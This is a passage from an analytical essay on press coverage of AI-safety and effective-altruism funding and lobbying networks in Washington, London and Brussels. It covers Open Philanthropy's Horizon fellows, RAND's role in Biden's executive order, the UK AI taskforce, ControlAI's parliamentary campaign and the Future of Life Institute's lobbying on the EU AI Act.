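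The first class of fellows cost $2,869,940, according to a grant page that names fifteen fellows and their hosts (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Five of them went into government, including two to the Senate. The other ten went to think tanks, research centres and similar bodies, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group not known for focusing on extinction risk.

Much larger sums went to think tanks directly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he saw fit. He had been CSET's founding director and then oversaw technology and national security policy in Biden's White House.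 Open Philanthropy says the April gift was for a policy training programme and a research fund, and that it was recommended by Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's case studies of field-building. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further $10.5 million in October, which brings RAND's total for the year to $26 million.

Politico also described the network's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led an investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, Matheny had just joined a trust that could choose some of Anthropic's directors, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy did not deny these ties, but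 said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any profit from his Anthropic stake would go to philanthropy.

The report's most telling document is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had served with Matheny in the White House. Alstott sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had asked for privacy because the document was not yet final, which is a good reason to keep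 a draft offline but a weaker one to hide its source.

The email is strong evidence that one well-placed researcher was promoting a particular law quietly and widely. It is much weaker evidence that his employer's donor was involved. Politico introduced the email by noting that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $5 million in the same month, which invites readers to connect the two events, but it printed no evidence that the funder had asked for the proposal or knew of it. The recipients also belonged to a different billionaire's network, so Alstott was seeking support outside the network Politico was describing.

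### What the critics inferred, and the replies

Most of the report's conclusions about motive and effect come from critics. Deborah Raji, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller rivals with less dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a rule that applies only to the largest developers can also stop other companies from growing that large.

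The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". Clark's tweet counts against the idea that the network was promoting licences on Anthropic's behalf.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to deal with AI once and then move on. He worried that time spent on extinction would leave less for the harms of existing systems. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both, but Venkatasubramanian's concern was about legislators.

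Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected on conflict-of-interest grounds, arguing that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, whatever the funder's motives. Politico quoted him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but supplied the word "industry" itself, in brackets. That is a broad term for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose main donor held a stake in one AI company. Stretton's rule would apply to Open Philanthropy even if the donor had held no stake.

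Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, although Politico found wording from 2022 that complicates the last denial. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), published nearly seven weeks later, he added that Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. This rule guards against a company that wants a clause in a bill, but it does little about a funder with a general worry, who can hope that well-informed people will come to share it without ever mentioning a bill.

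Zwetsloot also told Politico that Horizon now operated independently, but he did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in a grants database, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The next largest gift it lists for that year is $125,000. Horizon may well have chosen and placed its fellows without interference, but it could hardly have survived in that form without Good Ventures' money.

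David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the strongest criticism. According to Politico's summary, he thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's backers, and he compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that looked independent. Venkatasubramanian called the arrangement "all kind of hidden". Yet Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's own website, and the funder's grant page lists the first fellows by name. A reporter could trace the funding with some work, but a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office would probably not have known to look.

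### "Web", "playbook" and "coordinated"

The October report doesn't use any of the four strategy terms, "Overton window," "theory of change," "inside game" and "field-building." The exact label "EA-aligned" doesn't appear either, but the reporter, Bordelon, calls Open Philanthropy "closely aligned" with effective altruism in his own voice and later refers to its "alignment" with the movement. He doesn't say whether he means belief, money or staff.

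The word "web", which suggests a plan, is mostly Bordelon's own, as in the "sprawling web of AI influence" that he says Open Philanthropy has built. "Network" would have described the same facts. "Web" also implies that someone at the centre created it, which is fair to the extent that one funder did choose all these recipients. It is less fair to the recipients. Levine said that many of the people the funder paid for AI policy work did not share its worries about catastrophe, and CSET pointed to some of its own researchers who emphasised present harms.

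The word "playbook" comes from Venkatasubramanian, who was comparing Open Philanthropy with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had recently built his own circle of influence in Washington. Venkatasubramanian saw both as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". The comparison is evidence against the idea that effective altruists invented something sinister. If two billionaires with different aims pay for experts in the same way, the method is common among rich people who want to influence Washington. Readers may still dislike it, as Venkatasubramanian did.

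The article ends on the word "coordinated," in a quote from Raji. She was comparing effective altruists with a loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups that wanted Congress to deal with current harms. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she said. "And so they're much more coordinated." She inferred coordination from shared belief, and Politico reported no meeting, instruction or agreed plan to support that inference. She may only have meant that effective altruists spoke with one voice, which is an ordinary use of the word and probably true. If "coordinated" means joint planning, the article's clearest example is the Capitol Hill briefing that Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and others on her own side convened together in September.

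### RAND and Biden's executive order

In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to Matheny from its senior Republican that summarises the findings. RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the safety and reporting rules for advanced models. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before the signing, and a spokesman described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also says that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate panel in September.

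This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the October report because it connects named people to a particular text, but it doesn't show who was influencing whom. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who runs a research centre at RAND, said that the order's provisions on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) had appeared in companies' commitments to the White House months before his team's report on the subject. He said neither he nor his centre had worked on the order. He also said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do" and complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone".

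In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview for Politico's own newsletter, Schreckinger (2023) asked Bordelon what was wrong with a think tank shaping policy. Bordelon said it was not necessarily unusual for officials to move from the White House to a think tank that stayed close to it, but that the link to an ideological movement tied to the leading AI companies had caused concern. He had obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees voiced this concern.

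He then called RAND "just one piece of a broader machine that effective altruists are building in Washington". As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often gives money with few conditions beyond the area of work. Thinkers who doubt the danger become reluctant to criticise such a generous donor on the record, and think tanks across the city start to repeat one another, creating an echo chamber. The word "machine" suggests a designer, but if he is right, a funder can change what Washington talks about without directing anyone. I think this account is enough to explain the facts he reported.

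The newsletter, VentureBeat and the Senate letter repeat passages from the RAND report, but none of those passages contains any of the five terms. In the newsletter, Bordelon again describes Open Philanthropy as "aligned with effective altruism". The term "EA-aligned" appears in VentureBeat's article, in a quotation about a book club that Anthropic's head of information security helped to run for "anyone who considers themselves EA-aligned". The label there is a casual self-description.

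VentureBeat's reporter had written about RAND's work on model weights a day before Politico's story appeared, without noticing that all five authors had strong ties to effective altruism. Nevo thought the ties should surprise nobody, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, and anyone with long experience had probably met them. His point makes the ties weaker evidence of a plan, because they would exist with or without one, but readers may still want to know about them.

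A third Politico story that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, reported that six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, had written to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency in charge of a new AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST planned to fund outside research without announcing a competition. Their letter named no recipient, but Politico identified RAND through two anonymous sources. NIST said it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process, yet the story refers to RAND's "nascent partnership" with the agency as a fact. The lawmakers' own complaint was about procedure and the quality of the research, and a footnote in their letter cited a RAND paper on biosecurity that had not gone through academic peer review.

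### The culture clash

Politico's other long report of December 2023, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, also by Bordelon, focused on effective altruists as people. It described a "small army" of them arriving in the capital with the fervour of religious converts. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult and said its members liked to go by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried had. Others mentioned a shared house in Northwest Washington and a taste for polyamory. Such details make a group look strange and close-knit, but people who live together can still disagree about policy.

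The article's most quoted phrase, "an epic infiltration", came from a biosecurity researcher who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with what Bordelon called "EA-linked funders". Bordelon also uses "EA-funded" and "EA-affiliated", which are more specific about the kind of tie. Again, "EA-aligned" and the four strategy terms do not appear. By the end of the article, Bordelon writes in his own voice that effective altruists had "infiltrated key policy nodes". Infiltration involves concealing an allegiance, and the article gives no example of a fellow who had done so.

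Connell, one of two witnesses who gave more concrete accounts, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy funds, had repeatedly pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win the center's next grant. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. If Connell's account is accurate, the pressure came from managers guessing what a donor wanted, much as Bordelon had described in the newsletter.

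Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left the movement about five years earlier, remembered "many conversations" about how to make officials take existential risk seriously. This is the closest any of Politico's 2023 reports comes to showing shared strategic intent. Torres was describing what MIRI would later call moving the Overton window, though without using that phrase. The conversations show a common aim, but Torres admitted to having lost touch with what went on behind the scenes and did not claim to know whether the participants had divided up the work.

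The same article contains much that is hard to reconcile with a smooth takeover. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers were having trouble because they asked for huge things and seemed arrogant. An anonymous researcher said that frightening talk impresses policymakers for two meetings, but they then forget it unless something practical follows. Incrementalists inside the movement would make the same complaints a few months later.

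Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that people had also dismissed the organization's early work on pandemics as speculative, and that evidence about catastrophes is limited because they have not happened yet. Samuel Hammond, an economist whom Politico calls an ally of effective altruism, in turn accused the movement's critics of being "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists". He named no hidden sponsor, so his accusation is no better supported than theirs.

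Hanson also said that money for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. That imbalance did not last, and in 2024 Politico's follow-up, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described "a loosely coordinated campaign" by a rival group led by IBM and Meta, whose members included the chipmaker Nvidia and the investors Andreessen Horowitz. Here the reporter used "coordinated" in his own voice to describe companies.

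### How the claim changed in the retelling

Four days after the October report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico had not used the word "covertly". It had quoted two critics who thought the arrangement was hidden or masked, and Lazzaro presented their suspicion as Politico's finding. She also described Silicon Valley as trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside", a phrase close to "inside game". Her next paragraphs list what Amazon, Apple and other companies spend on lobbying, which makes a charity worried about AI and the companies selling it look like a single interest.

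Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) put infiltration in the headline two months before Politico quoted anyone using the word. The blog wrote that Open Philanthropy's money was "being laundered" through Horizon, although Politico had described the payments as lawful. It said Politico's article "concludes" that civil society groups face a coordinated opponent, but that conclusion was Raji's. It also added a motive, citing an unnamed "surveillance state insider" who believed that investors were spreading panic because AI is easy to copy and they needed the law to keep small competitors out. It reduced the defences of the Horizon arrangement to a footnote about "pious defenses" and dismissed Levine's argument about licensing as "patent nonsense".

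Conservative outlets also described the network in political terms. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" and its network "vast", citing Moskovitz and Tuna's donations to Democrats. The donations are on record, but two of the four senators the article names as hosts, Rounds and Young, are Republicans. To its credit, the outlet printed Levine's denial and asked all the organisations for comment.

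The New American made more changes. Raji had worried that experts paid by Open Philanthropy could help lock in the leading companies' advantage, but the article has her contending that the funder wants licensing for that purpose. It omits Venkatasubramanian's "playbook" remark about Eric Schmidt, but its closing paragraph accuses Open Philanthropy of following "the authoritarian playbook". It also misstates a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion.

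The RAND story was distorted in the same way. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents", a larger role than the drafts and recommendations others reported. Liberty Nation called the think tank a "tech company". In September 2024, the Senate letter to Matheny called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, and cited Politico as its source, but no company owned or ran Open Philanthropy. The letter also made RAND's work on the order part of an accusation that the Biden administration was planning to censor Americans through AI.

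None of these retellings uses any of the five terms. They allege covert influence, laundering and authoritarianism, but had no strategy document to quote. The case against the network therefore did not begin with this vocabulary, though the vocabulary may have added to it later.

### Scarce expertise and thin disclosure

According to Politico, both supporters and critics of the network attributed its growth largely to Washington's shortage of staff who understand technology. Zwetsloot had seen the problem while recruiting for CSET, where technical people knew AI but had no policy experience and were risky to hire. Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, introduces them to possible hosts and, if both sides agree, pays them for a year or two. Most earn $105,000 a year, far less than an AI company would pay. One member of the first class helped run the government's programme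 of free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped government would one day have its own experts to counter corporate lobbyists, so that such fellowships would no longer be needed.

The shortage of experts was real, and others had noticed it before Horizon existed. *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (April 2021) urged more committees to create fellowships for science and engineering graduates. Horizon and Open Philanthropy also pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science place fellows in Congress. The shortage and these precedents explain why a senator would accept a free expert. Stretton asked whether someone with an interest in the outcome should be paying for that expert. The shortage makes his question more pressing, because an office without its own specialists is less able to notice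 one-sided advice.

The law allowed the arrangement. Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. Disclosure rules required little. Stretton's organisation, POGO, complained that Congress had no proper system for enforcing its own ethics rules on fellows, and called on it to add safeguards. POGO quoted a warning that there were no official records on congressional fellows and no disclosure that would reveal conflicts of interest. In the 2021 testimony, the House had been asked to publish a regularly updated register of fellows with their host offices and areas of expertise, mainly so that staff could find specialists already working there.

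The public therefore learned about Horizon's fellows largely from Horizon and Open Philanthropy, which chose to publish names and placements, and from reporters who read what they published. Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A public register of fellows that also named their funders would have met most of that demand and covered every other sponsor on Capitol Hill.

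## How was the story told in London?

In London, the government itself published the advisers' names. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), issued a progress report that listed its advisory board, new researchers and outside partners. A week later, and a month before Bordelon's story about the Horizon fellows, Politico's European edition ran Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The headline uses none of the five terms, but it does use "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

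### A taskforce that changed its purpose

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had set up the taskforce in spring 2023 to promote British AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe its original job as securing "sovereign capabilities" and getting AI into wide use, with £100 million of public money. In June the government turned it towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. The government's press release on his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised "vital AI safety research". In March Hogarth had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he had written publicly that "we are not powerless to slow down this race" to build AI as capable as people.

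Ritchie and colleagues mention several things that could have changed Sunak's mind, including ChatGPT, the two open letters of that spring and a meeting in May with the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, who discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on the ethics of AI as early as 2018. Ritchie and colleagues are not neutral judges of the policy field's influence, because they wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is part of that field, and Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI that their history cites. Still, the May meeting matters more to a charge of capture than anyone's membership of a philosophical movement, because the people persuading Sunak ran the companies that any new rules would bind.

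The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its vice chair was Matt Clifford, an investor who was also Sunak's representative for the summit. The other four members were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth reported that the department had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived in June.

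The taskforce's partners included ARC's testing team, the Center for AI Safety and Jeff Alstott of RAND. The British government published Alstott's name in September, though in April he had asked the recipients of his licensing proposal to keep it off the public internet. Computer Weekly, a trade paper, covered the appointments as staffing news.

In Washington, a charity paid the Horizon fellows, who worked in the offices of the legislators they advised. The taskforce, by contrast, spent public money, answered to ministers and had its spending in the department's accounts, so Tim Stretton's objection to interested funders hardly applied. There was still a narrower worry that grants, jobs and friendships from earlier in the advisers' careers might influence their advice. The progress report had one sentence on this, which was that appointments would comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts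 of interest.

### The charge of capture

British writers were suspicious before the taskforce's chair was appointed. Tiratelli (2023) used the word "infiltrating" in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, which the left-wing site Novara Media published in April, six months before Naked Capitalism used the word about Congress.

The most detailed charge came shortly before the summit in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens. The report examined four people connected with the taskforce and called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented the findings to a wider audience and referred readers to Clarke's Politico article for further concerns about ARC.

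The links they found are real. Christiano worked at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. He also shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky later advised ARC, which became one of the government's partners. David Krueger, then at Cambridge and helping the taskforce plan its research, had received five grants totalling about $2.3 million from funders close to effective altruism. He had also worked as a freelance careers mentor for 80,000 Hours.

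Some of the presentation is less careful than the research. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, although research grants usually pay for students and equipment, and neither account explains what these grants paid for. Byline Times also said that effective altruism "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Sam Bankman-Fried did this, but it has little to do with a researcher who tests AI models. Christiano's years at OpenAI were already public, since the government had listed them in its own report.

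Only Christiano and Krueger had documented ties to effective altruism. The case against Clifford was that DeepMind's founders had invested in his company, and the case against Bengio was that Google had given his institute about $10 million over several years. The Citizens nevertheless concluded that the "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained why distant risks were on the summit's agenda. The dates make this doubtful, because Sunak announced an AI safety summit in June and the taskforce did not announce Christiano's and Krueger's roles until September. They may have influenced what the summit discussed, but their seats on the taskforce can hardly explain why Sunak called it. Neither investigation mentions the three national security officials on the board, who had their own reasons to worry about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

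Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and what the conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice. DSIT answered neither question and did not respond to a general request for comment. The government had been open about whom it appointed, but that did not disclose their interests.

Neither investigation uses any of the five terms. Both describe organisations such as 80,000 Hours as "EA-affiliated" in the writers' own voice, and Byline Times also calls Christiano "an EA evangelist". "Affiliated" at least suggests a connection readers could check, and the writers usually gave one in these cases.

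### Doom at Bletchley Park

The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The day before, ITPro Today ran a report from London, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), whose headline included the phrase "Doom Is on the Agenda". In a speech the previous week, Sunak had warned that humanity could "lose control of AI completely", though he called this unlikely.

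The report doesn't mention effective altruism or use any of the five terms. It attributes Sunak's interest in AI catastrophe to his political needs. He led an unpopular party with an election approaching, Britain wanted influence after leaving the European Union, and many researchers and civil society leaders thought he was courting technology companies. On this account, Sunak took up the subject because it made Britain look important and did not require him to regulate anyone, rather than because anyone had captured him.

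Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more practical explanation. He said Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the Group of Seven, which had just published a voluntary code for AI companies. The two explanations are compatible, since a country looking for a role will naturally pick one that nobody else has taken.

The summit's guest list was more varied than the talk of capture suggests. According to ITPro Today, Vice President Kamala Harris's office had helped to get civil society leaders invited, and Deborah Raji, a critic of the Washington network, was expected to attend. After the summit, MPs questioned Clifford in public, and the committee's chair asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system counted as a safety risk. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk."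 He then described the risk of "social harms" as part of the same concern. This definition was broader than the one his critics attributed to the summit, though he gave it in response to the committee's question.

By December the charge had reached spiked, a libertarian magazine at the other end of British politics from Novara. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It argued that effective altruism and several related subcultures would have stayed obscure if billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz had not bought them respectability.

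If the AI safety network did capture Westminster, it gained rather little. The summit produced a declaration that both China and the United States signed, an international panel to report on the science, and plans for more summits. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. But Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, mocked him as an "inaction man". People who had signed a letter demanding a pause would have wanted much more. The outcome better supports a different complaint, that AI companies gained a flattering conversation about their own power and no new legal duties.

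The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar complaint. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites Clarke's Politico article when it argues that fears about existential risk diverted attention from the harm companies were already doing. Techdirt's *2023*, an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, makes a stronger claim. It cites "the reporting on Rishi Sunak's AI agenda", along with coverage of Biden's executive order, as evidence of an "influence operation". The essay contains none of the five terms, and its main addition to the reporting is that effective altruist funders had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. That total shows that the field had rich backers, but not whether any of them asked Sunak for a summit.

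The institute's later history also fits poorly with the idea that it was captured. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that its focus had been security "from the start", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked it to study social harms, including manipulation of public opinion, and that it had invited applications for grants on them. The institute had therefore done some work on the present harms it was accused of neglecting, and it was ministers who announced the narrower focus.

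### ControlAI lobbies in the open

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but then did not legislate. ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians that November. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by ControlAI, proposes first designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing "every relevant person in the democratic process", including civil servants and journalists as well as lawmakers, and convincing them to take a stance. This is a theory of change, although ControlAI doesn't call it one, and it depends on Gabriel Alfour's view that politicians will listen.

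In Britain, the work is mainly meetings with one parliamentarian at a time. ControlAI has briefed more than 150 of them, as well as the Prime Minister's office, and says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. In its report on 2025, it said it had won over 110 of them with a team of fewer than 15 people. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* put the number of British supporters at over 125, and the number of lawmakers briefed in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany at more than 400. The success rate probably overstates how well the method works, because a politician who agrees to a meeting about superintelligence is likely to be more receptive than one who doesn't. Parliament has well over 1,300 members, so fewer than one in ten had signed.

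ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they signed, is moderate. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign it and ask for nothing beyond the party's own manifesto. Fewer parliamentarians have backed drastic measures. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI counted just over ten MPs behind an amendment it had advised on, which would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

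Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill, but the campaign group ControlAI wrote all of it and publicized the fact. In an endorsement on the group's website, the actor Stephen Fry calls it "ControlAI's Bill". *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported ControlAI's authorship in a single sentence and added that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Politico, by contrast, could not tie a Horizon fellow to any line of a bill.

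Reporters treated this as ordinary campaigning. Ahmed (2026), Fortune's executive editor for Europe, introduces Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as "leading the charge via the campaign group ControlAI" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. Headlines about the September letter focused on what it asked for. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) described parliamentarians seeking international safeguards, while Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, called the same request a ban and reported the government's reply that this was not the right approach. Days later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, to give evidence. None of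 these outlets used any of the five terms, or wrote of infiltration or capture, in their headlines and summaries.

Disagreement continued, but it was about policy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

ControlAI asks for far more than Hogarth's taskforce ever did, so the size of the demand can't explain why reporters were suspicious in 2023. ControlAI's openness helped it avoid the same suspicion, since a group that publishes its plan, its list of supporters and its draft bill leaves reporters little to expose. In its report on 2025, ControlAI even boasts that "our playbook can be replicated across borders", using the word that one of Politico's critics had applied to Open Philanthropy as a reproach. It also helped that many more people took the danger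 seriously by 2026. The most important difference was probably that Christiano and Krueger were advising the state from the inside, where a conflict of interest can do real damage, while ControlAI can only make requests from outside.

ControlAI's methods are also familiar in Westminster. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate change, which few people would call an infiltration. ControlAI is less forthcoming about money. The page about its British work names its founder and best-known supporters but no donors, and Politico's reporting on Horizon began with donors.

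## How was the story told in Brussels?

Politico profiled an AI safety group in Brussels in November 2022, almost a year before it wrote about the networks in Washington and London. The group was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival and was lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. According to a summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, Politico linked FLI to Elon Musk, its most prominent donor, and to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires, meaning effective altruism. Politico also reported that most people thought FLI had been effective in Brussels, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it.

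Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the Act, thought FLI's lobbyists were pragmatic and knew both the law and the technology, though they sometimes worried too much. Others feared that attention to unlikely dangers would distract from pressing ones, as critics in Washington would a year later. Politico saw FLI's links to effective altruism and to Musk as liabilities. Musk had funded the group, and lawmakers might hesitate to meet it because he had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs.

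NEWS.am's summary contains none of the five terms. The remarks about ties and ideology are the reporter's own. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, spoke of harms that had already happened: plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms built to hold people's attention.

### The fight over general-purpose AI

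The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for risky uses. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use, so its developer largely escaped those duties, while a small company that built a hiring tool on it might not. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted most of the responsibility to fall on the developer, who chooses the training data and can test the model before anyone else builds on it. Opponents compared the models to hammers and said the law should regulate uses. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, apparently to protect European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) answered that companies could ignore such codes, as X had when it left the EU's code on disinformation. FLI's side won the main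 point, and binding duties for these developers have applied since August 2025.

Many people who had no sympathy for effective altruism wanted the same thing. On the biggest dispute about the Act, groups that worried about discrimination agreed with FLI, which worried about extinction. The Mozilla Foundation joined the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, in a policy brief against exempting the original developers. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a digital-rights group based in Berlin, published recommendations for governing general-purpose AI after a workshop with academics and other civil society groups. In the last stage of the negotiations, FLI and Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, both signed an open letter from the campaign group Avaaz that urged negotiators to reject voluntary codes.

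FLI had told effective altruists about its approach ten months before the profile appeared. In *AMA*, Brakel and Uuk (2022), the only two members of the EU team, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. They gave their priorities as reducing "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and regulating autonomous weapons. When a reader asked for their theory of change, they gave most of one without repeating the phrase. They lobbied the EU institutions on the AI Act because it was the first such law from a major regulator and could lead others to pass similar laws. They lobbied national capitals on weapons because the EU has little say over defence.

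Another reader asked whether people who worked on bias and fairness wanted to collaborate. The pair replied that they coordinated with other technology groups in Brussels and had backed a statement by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties organisations. This was coordination in the strict sense, or close to it, and they volunteered the information. But their partners were the kind of groups that complained in Washington of facing a coordinated opponent.

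The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used milder language for a general audience. On its widely used website about the AI Act, it gives its first European priority as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". That line omits the word "existential", although the same page says that FLI works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks". A critic could treat the difference as an example of what MIRI said about groups that dilute their message in public, but it is a mild one, since the page names FLI as the site's owner and prints FLI's number in the EU's register of lobbyists.

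### Who spent what

FLI spent €446,619 on lobbying the EU in 2024, including salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. FLI reported this figure in the EU Transparency Register, and the Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* checked the entry in March 2026. The entry lists six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time posts. Since September 2021 the register has not required non-commercial organisations to state a lobbying budget.

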